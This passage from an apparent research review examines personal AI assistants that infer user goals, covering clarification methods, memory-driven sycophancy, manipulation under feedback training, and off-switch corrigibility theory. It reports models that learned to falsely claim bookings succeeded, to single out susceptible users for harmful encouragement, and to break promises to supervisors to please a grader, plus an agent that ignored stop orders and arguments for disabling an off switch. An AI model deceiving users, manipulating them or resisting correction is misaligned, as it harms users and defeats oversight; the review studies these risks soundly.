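The design describes an autonomous agent with needs of its own, so a developer would have to decide where a user's goals enter. One option is the configurator, which sets objectives and could adjust the cost module to penalise a missed client meeting this week and a late arrival next week. A developer could also make serving the user part of the intrinsic cost and let the critic learn what that involves. This resembles an assistance game, in which the objective is fixed and the estimate of it changes. In either case, the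 system still needs a way to infer the goal and represent its uncertainty about it. It would also need more than short-term memory to use a note from March.

By 2026, researchers had built some of the proposed parts, covering prediction and control. *Einstein World Models* (2026) cites LeWorldModel, which learns this kind of abstract prediction from images, and Causal-JEPA, which learns by intervening on its internal representations of objects. *LePlanner* (2026) adds a controller that plans with learned world models. No personal assistant with all six modules seems to exist.

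### Parts joined as text

In a typical language-model agent, the memory store returns a few records, the user model is a paragraph of prose, and a forecast is another paragraph or part of the language model's reasoning. The agent's program puts all of this in the context window with the request, and the language model writes the next action.

Most products use this approach, mainly because it is flexible. AssistanceZero needs a developer to define a family of goals in advance, but a sentence can express almost any goal. Developers can add a calendar or replace the underlying model without retraining everything else. Users can read and correct the records if the product shows them.

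The drawback is that this approach leaves unspecified much of what an assistance game spells out. A profile that reads "prefers to be home in the evening" gives no probability or alternative, and does not show whether the user said it or the model guessed it. Nothing specifies how far one new observation should change the assistant's view, or how bad an unwanted rebooking would be. The model may take all of this into account, but a developer cannot check that it does so consistently. Giving the model more time to think does not reliably help. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

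### Bringing explicit uncertainty to language models

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR, which adds goal inference and prediction to a language model without training it. They define an assistance game whose state includes the conversation and whose possible goals are written descriptions. In their question-answering test, the model proposes five descriptions and weights each by how well it fits what the user has said. For a possible question, REVOIR simulates the user's answer, updates the weights and estimates how good the best action would then be. It subtracts a penalty for making the user read the question and write an answer, and asks only if the result is better than acting immediately.

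A question can remove a lot of uncertainty without helping the assistant decide what to do. If the user is equally likely to want a window or an aisle seat, asking which they prefer won't help it decide whether to rebook. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with methods of this kind on ambiguous questions. Those methods gave almost equally good answers but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions with GPT-5.4-mini.

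They also tested REVOIR on cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56 per cent of the preferences of users it had not seen before. A model trained to ask good questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied on the corrections. All the users were simulated, though, and REVOIR looks only one question ahead.

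In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) train the language model itself. They start with a detailed description of a photograph, hide between 1 and 15 details and rewrite the rest as a short request. A simulated user knows the full description but answers only what the assistant asks. The assistant then writes its own description for an image generator, and its reward is the share of hidden details it recovers.

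When allowed one question for each hidden detail, the model recovered 27.7 per cent of the details before training and 78.2 per cent after. Without questions, it recovered about 14 per cent both before and after, so the gain came from asking better questions rather than guessing better. When it could decide for itself when to stop, it asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. In a study with 76 people, the trained assistant helped participants match a target image better, with fewer questions and in less time. This is encouraging, but participants had the image in front of them and could answer any question about it, whereas people are often less sure of what they want from their own week.

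Laidlaw and colleagues had suggested training chatbots in a similar way, with one model playing a user who has a hidden task and another, which knows the task, judging the result. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested almost exactly this arrangement and found that the outcome depends heavily on which model plays the user. Training with a language model told to act like a user raised the assistant's score with that simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But in a study with 283 participants, who worked on writing tasks with a small model, people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 51 per cent of the time. When the simulated user had been trained on real people's messages, they preferred the trained assistant 58 per cent of the time. Like AssistanceZero's results, these findings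 indicate that an unrealistic human model can produce an assistant that performs well only in simulation.

What the assistant learns also depends on how it is rewarded. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) rewards the assistant with the simulated user's ratings of its replies. A pleasant reply can then be rewarded as much as a useful one, though this is less likely if the judge knows the hidden goal. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains assistants to follow numerical penalties, so a developer or user could in principle specify how burdensome a question is.

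An assistant may not need to resolve all of its uncertainty about the user's goals. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to complete only text that another model can easily predict and to stop where the programmer faces a real choice. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time and accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often. A travel assistant could likewise fill in the passenger's details and stop at the choice of flight. But predictability is a poor guide to harm. Once the user has selected a flight, clicking "Confirm" is highly predictable, but it still uses up the free change.

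### Errors that pass from one part to the next

When the parts of an assistant exchange conclusions as text, one part can treat another's guess as evidence. In the flight example, one search for later flights gives a probability of 0.62 that the user wants to change the flight, if the assistant assumes β = 0.5. Suppose it writes "wants to change the flight" in its memory store, then reads the note an hour later and treats it like an answer from the user, which would be correct 95 per cent of the time. This multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19 and raises the probability to 0.97, although the user has done nothing new.

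If an unwanted rebooking is worth −40, this probability is just above the 0.96 threshold for acting without asking, so the assistant rebooks. But at the true probability of 0.62, rebooking is worth −8.9 on average and asking is worth 4.2. The mistake can then produce more false evidence, because a user who keeps the new flight to avoid paying for another change looks the same in the log as a user who wanted it.

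A strong false belief can also make the assistant misread what the user does next. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a person and a robot that take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. At a certain point, only one move makes sense for the shape the person wants, while the other shape allows that move and one more. If b is the robot's belief in the right shape, seeing the person make the right move raises it to at most

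2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.3, the result is about 0.46, so the robot still assigns the wrong shape a higher probability and completes it. If the robot's initial probability for the wrong shape is above two-thirds, no move by the person can prevent this. The problem disappears if the robot interprets the person's moves as chosen to inform it.

In a personal assistant, that starting belief may come from a stored profile. If consolidation has turned one refusal of a late flight into "always takes early flights", the assistant may discount several later searches for late flights. Unlike the person in the building game, the user can object in words, but has to notice the problem before the booking goes through.

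The system can make a mistake even when every part works correctly on the information it has. If the memory store still lists a free change that the user already used last week, the world model will wrongly predict no fee and the decision rule will approve the booking. Tests of the world model and the decision rule would not reveal the error.

An assistant that links each conclusion to the observations behind it, as the General User Model does, can check that it counts each observation only once. It also needs a record of who took each action. AssistanceZero's input shows which player last changed each block, so the network can distinguish its own guesses from the person's choices.

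### Testing the whole system

A test of the whole assistant should first measure the result for the user. The tester needs to know the user's goal and keep it from the assistant. The tester should also change the goal from time to time, because a test with fixed goals cannot show whether the assistant's old conclusions interfere with its later work. The score should include the harm done by wrong actions and the user's effort in answering the assistant's questions and repairing its mistakes.

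To find the cause of a failure, a tester can replace one part's output with the correct output, as Liu and colleagues did when they gave their world models the correct hidden facts. It is also important to replace the outputs of several parts at once. Suppose an assistant handles 60 of 100 tasks well, 63 with perfect memory, 64 with perfect knowledge of the user's goals, and 90 with both. Each fix alone helps little because the other fault still makes the same tasks fail, so a developer who tried the fixes only one at a time might abandon both.

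Testers could also plant a false record, count the later decisions it changes, check whether the assistant's confidence grows without new evidence, and see whether one correction by the user removes every copy of the record and every conclusion drawn from it. Most of this testing can begin in simulation, but Suh and colleagues' results show why it also needs real users. Tests with those users would have to run for much longer than they do now. Coco's ten users tried it for a week, and AssistanceZero's participants each built a single assigned house, so neither study could show the effects of a false record after six months.

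## Flattery, manipulation and changes in what the user wants

In an assistance game, the assistant cannot change the user's goal θ, so it can earn more reward only by serving that goal better. Real users change their minds about what they want, and an assistant that talks to someone every day can influence those changes. If its developer trains it on the user's approval, it can raise its score by improving the result or by changing the user who judges it.

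Suppose the user whose flight has moved would rate the 20:00 flight 5 out of 10 because it lands late. The assistant could search for a long time and find a connection that the user would rate 7. Or it could keep remarking that ambitious people don't mind late flights, until the user rates the 20:00 flight 8. Training on ratings would reinforce the remarks more than the search. Neither the developer nor the assistant has to intend this, because training strengthens whatever behavior tends to come before a high rating.

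Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful to them. Like manipulation, it earns approval without improving the result, but it mostly confirms what users already think instead of changing it.

### When the assistant can change the preferences it serves

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual mathematics of decisions to cover this case. In their model, θ stands for the user's "cognitive state", which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the user judges an outcome. A single function gives the probabilities of the next state of the world and the next state of the user:

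T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

In an assistance game, θ′ always equals θ. Here, action a can change θ, and different versions of the user can give the same action different rewards. The objective "maximise the user's reward" is therefore incomplete until the developer decides which version of the user should judge the assistant's actions.

In their simplest example, Bob has two possible cognitive states. At first he does not want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories, and he gives each showing a reward of −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each further showing +100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original views. The table compares two policies over three steps, counting a step without conspiracy theories as 0.

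| Who judges | Conspiracy theories at every step | None |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 0 |

Most people will side with Bob as he was at the start. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also describe influence that seems desirable. A user might hate the idea of exercise, give the first session −100 and every later one +100, and lose the taste for it after a break. The table would be identical, but siding with the earlier self would deprive the user of something they would come to enjoy. No formula based only on these numbers can be used to allow the influence towards exercise and rule out the influence towards conspiracy theories.

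Judging by initial preferences can also trap people. If the developer records Bob's preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the best policy by this standard is to keep him one, and to win him back if he drifts away. This approach also doesn't always prevent influence. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike a poet's life. An assistant that serves his ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

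Shortening the period over which the assistant plans does not reliably help. An assistant that considers only the next rating can't carry out a long campaign of persuasion, but it may well use clickbait, which gets a good rating immediately but reduces trust later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every version of the user would consider it at least as good as the assistant doing nothing. For both Bob and the reluctant exerciser, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

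### Models that learned to single out susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether this incentive has an effect in practice. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. The settings were therapy-style talks, bookings, advice about risky actions, and politics.

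In the booking setting, the model's booking tool returned an error that the user could not see, and users tended to give poor ratings when the model told them about it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the trip was a good idea, or to keep asking for details as if there had been no error. In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted support for them. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

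The researchers then had a small share of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible in this way, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and behaved badly only towards them. Those descriptions implied that the user was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when the descriptions did not imply this.

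Training can favour targeting harmful encouragement at even a very small group of users. Suppose 98 of 100 users give sound advice 1 point and harmful encouragement −1, and the other two do the reverse. Giving everyone sound advice scores 96 points, and giving everyone encouragement scores −96. A model that can tell the users apart and give each group what it prefers scores 100. Targeting therefore scores highest however small the group is, though the group must provide enough examples for the model to learn from. A personal assistant's user model readily supplies the clues needed to tell users apart.

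The model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored about the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, so these tests missed the problem. Adding safety data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three-quarters of the training material. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making them, which is harder to detect.

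Williams and colleagues designed some simulated users to reward harm, so the experiment shows how training with such users affects a model, but not how common such users are. The models were small by today's standards, although the effect also appeared in a model with 27 billion parameters.

Later evidence on how people rate answers is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human judgements that developers use to train models. It measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where the user was right. This counts against the common view that people simply teach models to flatter them. But in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote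 on answers to their own questions, the margin was 23.4 points for moral claims that the researchers' grading model classed as invalid. For such claims in the third collection, whose annotators were recruited across five countries, it was −2.3 points. The Chatbot Arena figure is more relevant to a personal assistant, which would also learn from people judging answers to their own questions. A weak average preference for agreement also does not rule out a small group of users who are susceptible to flattery.

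Replacing users with an AI judge does not necessarily solve the problem. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write marking criteria for "supportiveness", the criteria penalised answers that challenged the user's position. They then trained a small model with criteria for 20 such values. After training with criteria that emphasised the values, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of cases, compared with 36.9 per cent after training with the opposite criteria. The gap is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. When they chose 20 values at random, emphasising them increased inappropriate agreement for some values and reduced it for others.

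### Training that makes models side with their grader

During training, a model's reward comes from a grader, which may be a person, a program or another model. When the grader rewards what the user wants, a model that tries to get a high reward is hard to distinguish from one that tries to help the user. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader.

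In one experiment, two copies of the same model were trained on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

The researchers applied this to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. On a range of coding tasks, later versions also tended to favour the grader's preferred programming style more when it conflicted with that of users or developers.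 The documents also made both copies of the early version break the promise much less often than before. Comparing the two copies largely allows for this, because both had read documents about honesty. The results do not show how often the released o3, which had safety training, would behave this way.

If an assistant learns from its user's ratings, the user is the grader. A model that tries to score well with its grader will then aim for high ratings, and the answers that earn them may not be what the user wants on reflection. If the company instead rewards frequent use, such a model will have an incentive to keep people coming back even when they would be better off closing the app.

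### Whether memory makes assistants more sycophantic

A memory store can prolong sycophancy, because an assistant that has recorded a user's belief can defer to it months later, even if the user never mentions it again. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested whether assistants do this.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) is unusual in using real people's conversations. Thirty-eight students used a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not even suggest that the user was at fault. The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversation, or with a short memory profile drawn from it.

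Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested fourteen models on 3,298 messages written for synthetic people, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the person. They counted only agreement with claims that the model should have corrected or qualified. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues at the software company Writer simulated conversations in which a user voices a misconception, then stored them in commercial memory systems. They measured how often models switched to the user's wrong answer on questions that the models had answered correctly without any context.

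In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested complete personal agents. A user makes a claim in one chat, then starts a new session and asks questions to which the claim might seem relevant. In the new session, the agent can use only the notes it chose to keep. The table shows how much more often answers were sycophantic or relied on the user's claim.

| Study | Model and task | Comparison | Change in percentage points |
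|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, personal advice | Memory profile vs no context | +45 |
| Jain and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, personal advice | Memory profile vs no context | +33 |
| Jain and colleagues | GPT-4.1 Mini, personal advice | Memory profile vs no context | +16 |
| Jain and colleagues | GPT-5.1, personal advice | Memory profile vs no context | Not significant |
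| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Average of 14 models, mixed claims | Profile vs no profile | +7.0 |
| Bensal and colleagues | GPT-5.2, moral questions | Mem0 vs full conversation | +35.5 |
| Bensal and colleagues | GPT-5.2, science and medicine | Mem0 vs full conversation | +2.4 |
| Mao and colleagues | 16 models in two agents | Claim saved vs not saved | +32.5 |

The tests differ too much for their effect sizes to be compared, but they indicate that short records often do more harm than the conversations they come from. With the students' full conversations instead of profiles, the increases for the first three models in the table were only 12, 2 and 4 points. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer in 5.7 per cent of cases with the full conversation and in 41.2 per cent with Mem0. Bensal and colleagues trace much of this to the step that extracts records, which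 tends to keep the user's claim and lose the assistant's objection. When the simulated user had accepted the correction during the conversation, the rate with Mem0 was only 6.9 per cent. A similar problem occurs when agents later treat ignored proposals as agreements, because in both cases the record omits how the other party responded.

Agents can also make a claim sound more certain than it was. In 38.8 per cent of Mao and colleagues' runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it. In one case, a user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right and asked for a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent stored this as a preference. When the user later requested a decluttering guide for a client, the agent recommended that the client catalogue every item using the same method.

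The 32.5-point difference may overstate the effect of saving, because an agent that finds a claim convincing is probably more likely to save it and to rely on it later. Newer models did much better overall. GPT-6-Sol relied on the claim in about 15 per cent of runs with one agent and 13 per cent with the other, compared with 71 and 53 per cent for GPT-5.5. But even in the newer models, the failure rate was more than twice as high when there was a saved note.

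Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a far higher figure in *PersistBench*: a median failure rate of 97 per cent across 18 models. They searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail and kept the most effective ones. The figure therefore shows that nearly all models have the weakness, but it is a poor guide to how often the weakness appears in ordinary use.

Personalisation can also make models less accepting of a user's view. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models randomly chosen descriptions of a user's background and personality. When the user asked for personal advice, a judging model compared answers written with and without the description. It rated the personalised answer as more accepting of the user's view of the problem in 26.8 per cent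 of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The personalised answers were more comforting and more hedged, but they challenged the user more. The descriptions made no consistent difference to judgments about whether the user was to blame in a conflict, and they did not systematically increase sycophancy on factual questions. In debates, however, they made the models more open to the user's position.

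The content of the profiles may explain part of the disagreement. Bensal and colleagues stored a belief that bore directly on the question, whereas Kelley and Riedl's descriptions were not written to match it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues likewise found that a profile of the wrong person had little effect. The effect of a matching profile in the same test also varied widely between models, raising inappropriate agreement by 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus.

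Memory can also correct a model's mistakes. When the user's stored belief was right, 72 to 87 per cent of the wrong answers to moral questions became correct. Models that use memory therefore seem to follow the user more closely whether the user is right or wrong, so an assistant still needs separate evidence that a user's belief is true.

### Personal data and persuasion

An assistant can also use what it knows about people to move them towards a view they do not hold. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that access to personal data made a language model more persuasive, while Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that personalisation mattered less than other factors. These findings can both be true, because the first comes from comparing persuasion with and without personal data, and the second from comparing personalisation with other ways of making a model persuasive. If personalisation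 helps but matters less than other methods, withholding personal data would not be enough to make an assistant harmless, since it could still persuade by those methods.

Long-term use may add to the effect. An assistant can return to a subject over many weeks, choose moments when the user is tired and observe which arguments work. If it has a personal world model, it can try out arguments on it before using them on the user.

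Models can also tailor information without arguing for anything. Jain and colleagues asked two models to explain policies on ten political topics. When a model had correctly inferred a student's politics from earlier conversations, the student rated its explanations as closer to their own views, by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Each explanation may be accurate, but a user who relies on the assistant for news would gradually hear less of opposing views.

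### Dependence and loss of judgement

An assistant can also weaken its user's judgement by making decisions for them, even if it doesn't change any particular opinion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations for patterns of disempowerment, in which people risk giving up their own judgement or control. The potential for disempowerment was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where it appeared in about 8 per cent. It was minimal in software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of use. Actual disempowerment was less common but followed a similar pattern across subjects.

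An average over all conversations would therefore hide most of the risk. A personal assistant handles private messages and family plans as well as office work, so its users may have more of the risky conversations than users of a coding tool. But patterns in conversations don't establish cause, because people who already find decisions hard may be more likely to ask for this kind of help. To find out whether an assistant causes dependence, researchers would have to assign people to it at random, follow them for months and test what they can do without it.

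Flattery may also distort how people judge their own conduct. Kelley and Riedl cite research in which sycophantic answers made people more convinced that they had behaved well and less willing to repair a conflict. If the assistant in the flight example assures the user that the client is being unreasonable, the user might rate the answer highly and lose the client as a result of it.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

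Developers could ask for ratings later, when the user has seen the consequences. A traveller who rates the assistant after the trip will not reward it for a booking that never existed. But someone whom the assistant talked out of travelling may never discover that the booking tool had failed. Delayed ratings may also reward successful manipulation, because they are the most exposed to the assistant's influence. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob gives the conspiracy theories their highest score at the end, after they have changed him.

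Users could instead state in advance which kinds of influence they welcome. Someone might ask the assistant to push them to exercise but never to try to change their politics. This would distinguish the reluctant exerciser from Bob, although Carroll and colleagues' model can't express wishes about influence directly. The assistant also has to keep to the request when the user later resists. In an experiment by Kelley and Riedl, one copy of a model spent ten rounds arguing with another copy for an immediate preference that conflicted with a long-term goal. The second copy gave in more often as the argument went on, and even more often when the first cited invented personal experience. But an assistant that never gave in would ignore users who had genuinely changed their minds.

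Another option is to limit what memory may affect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding or rewriting the profile when a task calls for factual correction or disagreement. In the flight example, the assistant could use its records to choose a seat but not to judge who was at fault in a quarrel with the client. Deciding which records are relevant to a question is difficult, because a profile that makes the assistant too agreeable about a diet may also contain the user's food allergy.

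Bensal and colleagues changed how Mem0 creates or presents its records. Sycophancy on moral questions was 41.0 per cent before the changes. The last column shows accuracy on a separate test of memory for long conversations, where Mem0 scored 73.6 per cent.

| Change | Sycophancy on moral questions | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the model that memories may be opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
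| Extract records from the assistant's replies too | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Replace separate records with a summary of both sides | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Better records can thus reduce sycophancy without harming recall, but none of these versions is ready for use. Versions that extracted information from the assistant's replies often recorded its corrections as the user's own views, so the user appeared to hold both views. The summaries could not reconcile old information with new, so contradictions would build up over the years. Mao and colleagues found that a strong instruction not to save claims reduced failures to the rate seen when the agent had saved nothing. That rate was still 35.6 per cent across all their models, because an answer can favour the user's claim even without a saved note.

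Finally, developers could measure what users can do without the assistant. Before getting an assistant, a hypothetical user handles 75 of 100 scheduling conflicts well. With its help they handle 90 well, but after a year they handle only 60 well alone. Measuring only the assisted results would show a gain of 15 and miss the loss of 15 in what the user can do unaided. Testing takes the user's time, however, and scores can fall for unrelated reasons such as illness or a harder job. Some losses are also harmless, since few people regret no longer knowing telephone numbers by heart. If developers rewarded the assistant for the user's unaided score, it could learn to withhold help from people who only want the task done. The user should therefore choose which abilities to keep, although an assistant consulted every day may influence that choice too.

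## Whether an assistant that infers goals will accept correction

A user who finds that an assistant has misjudged them, or has begun to steer them, needs to be able to stop it, but goal inference can get in the way. An assistant that is nearly certain its user wants the 20:00 flight may treat an order to stop the booking as a slip. Nobody has shown that the OpenClaw agent that kept deleting mail after three orders to stop was reasoning this way, and assistants built on language models do not normally calculate the value of obeying. The theory concerns the narrower question of whether an ideal assistant, whose only objective is to serve the user's goal, would let the user stop it.

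### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the question to a single decision. A robot can take an action worth U to a person, but it does not know U. It can act at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot and the person share one reward, as in any assistance game.

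In an invented example, an assistant considers an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the assistant waits for the user's decision and the user always decides correctly, the user allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The assistant does better when the user can stop it because the user's decision reflects information the assistant lacks.

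The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here π(U) is the probability that the user allows an action worth U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the user decides perfectly, and that it is positive whenever the assistant thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Even when the action has a 0.98 probability of being good, waiting is worth 9.8 and acting is worth 9.4. The proof relies on the user's decision depending on U. If the switch went off at random, waiting could never beat the better of the other two options.

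Real users make mistakes. Suppose the probability that an action is good is 0.98 and the user decides wrongly 5 per cent of the time. Compared with acting at once, waiting saves 0.38 on average because the user stops most of the bad actions, but loses 0.49 because the user also stops some good ones. Waiting is now worth 9.29 and acting 9.4. With these payoffs, the assistant has an incentive to act without waiting whenever the probability is above about 0.974. That can be the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

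*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The lesson for developers is still that an assistant accepts correction as long as its uncertainty is large compared with the user's error rate, so an overconfident assistant is hard to correct.

A developer could try to exploit this by making the assistant less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that the assistant was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it wait more and achieve less, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

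### When the assistant's model is wrong

These proofs assume that the assistant's beliefs are well founded, but people mostly need an off switch when something has gone wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) analyzes what happens if the reward function contains a programming error.

In Carey's example, an action is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, and the person knows which. A safe alternative is worth 1. In one system out of ten, a plus sign has replaced a minus sign, so the faulty system calculates that the action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the action whatever the person says. In one case out of twenty, the fault coincides with the bad outcome and the person loses 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the best possible result. Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty system calculates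 that obeying would give up at least 2.

Sign errors do happen. OpenAI reported that a bug flipped the sign of the reward while a language model was training. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to write nothing else. Nobody stopped the run because the researchers were asleep until it had finished.

A personal assistant is more likely to have a goal missing from its list. Suppose the list contains only goals that a rebooking would serve, so the assistant is certain that rebooking is worth +10. If it expects the user to decide wrongly 5 per cent of the time, waiting for the user to decide is worth only 9.5. When the user then says "stop" because a colleague will take the meeting, the assistant sees this as one of the mistakes it expected.

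### Fully updated deference

Another objection applies even to an assistant without bugs. In the off-switch game, the user's decision is the only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if there were other sources, a robot might disable its switch, collect the information and then decide. With a probability of 0.6 and a user who errs 5 per cent of the time, waiting for the user's decision is worth 5.3. An assistant that could find the right answer in the user's mail would get 6 by doing that and ignoring the switch.

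Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls the general form of this problem fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and reproduces an exchange about it with Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper. An uncertain assistant defers because the user knows something it does not. Once it has learned all it can from the user, it learns nothing new from an order to stop and has no reason to obey. If it can foresee reaching that point, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off.

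This does no harm if the assistant has reached the right conclusion. It is dangerous if the rule the assistant uses to learn from the user is wrong. Suppose a developer's rule assumes that Alice wants whatever she does. If she watches television on a thousand evenings and then asks the assistant to stop lining up episodes, it treats her request as one more piece of behaviour, outweighed by all those evenings. The assistant's initial uncertainty about her goal does not protect her, because it was never uncertain about the rule.

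An assistant has reason to defer to its user if it thinks the user's decisions serve the user's goal. An assistant built to believe that it can't learn this goal by observation would have no reason to think that, and so no reason to defer. Since no evidence could reduce its uncertainty, it would act on the average of the possible goals, as if it had a fixed goal.

Russell replies that an assistant which can still learn will act cautiously, ask permission and observe more. The off-switch argument also applies to continued observation. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, the user has no reason to object, and if it might be harmful, the assistant has a reason to let the user decide. In Russell's view, an assistant could become certain of a terrible goal only if its developer had given every better goal a starting probability of zero. Even if the developer had ruled out the true goal,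 a goal that gave the user 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit would probably leave them far better off than their own efforts would.

Yudkowsky answers that an assistant stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth collecting, which can happen well before it is certain. He also expects any learning rule that people can now write down to end up far from what they value. People would not need to stop an assistant with a perfect rule, but one wrong line in the rule would leave them unable to stop it. The article concludes that the two disagree about whether an AI system could end up with a wrong model of human goals that nobody can correct.

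Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that Russell's condition is harder to meet than it sounds. An assistant can have the true goal on its list and still settle on another if it is wrong about how people's goals lead to their actions. Russell's reply therefore requires both a complete list of goals and a good model of the user's mistakes, and having both is realistic only for narrow tasks such as changing a flight. A personal assistant has one advantage because its user keeps changing and so keeps producing new evidence, but a long record can outweigh that evidence, as it does for Alice.

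### Information that only one side has

The user in the original game knows everything that matters to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a user wants to delete some files and knows which of two versions of the operating system is running. The assistant has code for the job and knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

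| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks and the question does not reveal the type of code, the user should let it run the code only on the new version, which gives an average result of 1. The best plan without further communication is for the assistant to run old code without asking and ask only about new code, which gives 1.75. The user then knows that any code the assistant asks about is new. So even a perfectly rational user with a perfectly loyal assistant does better if the assistant sometimes acts without permission.

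If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user would make the right choice every time, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant able to communicate everything it has observed can always defer without loss. Partial measures are less reliable. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which the assistant defers less under the best plan when it is allowed one more possible message or the user is given more information. Their model also assumes that asking doesn't burden the user, which is seldom true when the user is busy. Their results are another reason why a request for approval should include what the assistant knows, such as the number of seats left.

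An assistant may also have reasons to keep information from the user, even when it shares the user's goal completely. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) identify three such reasons in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*.

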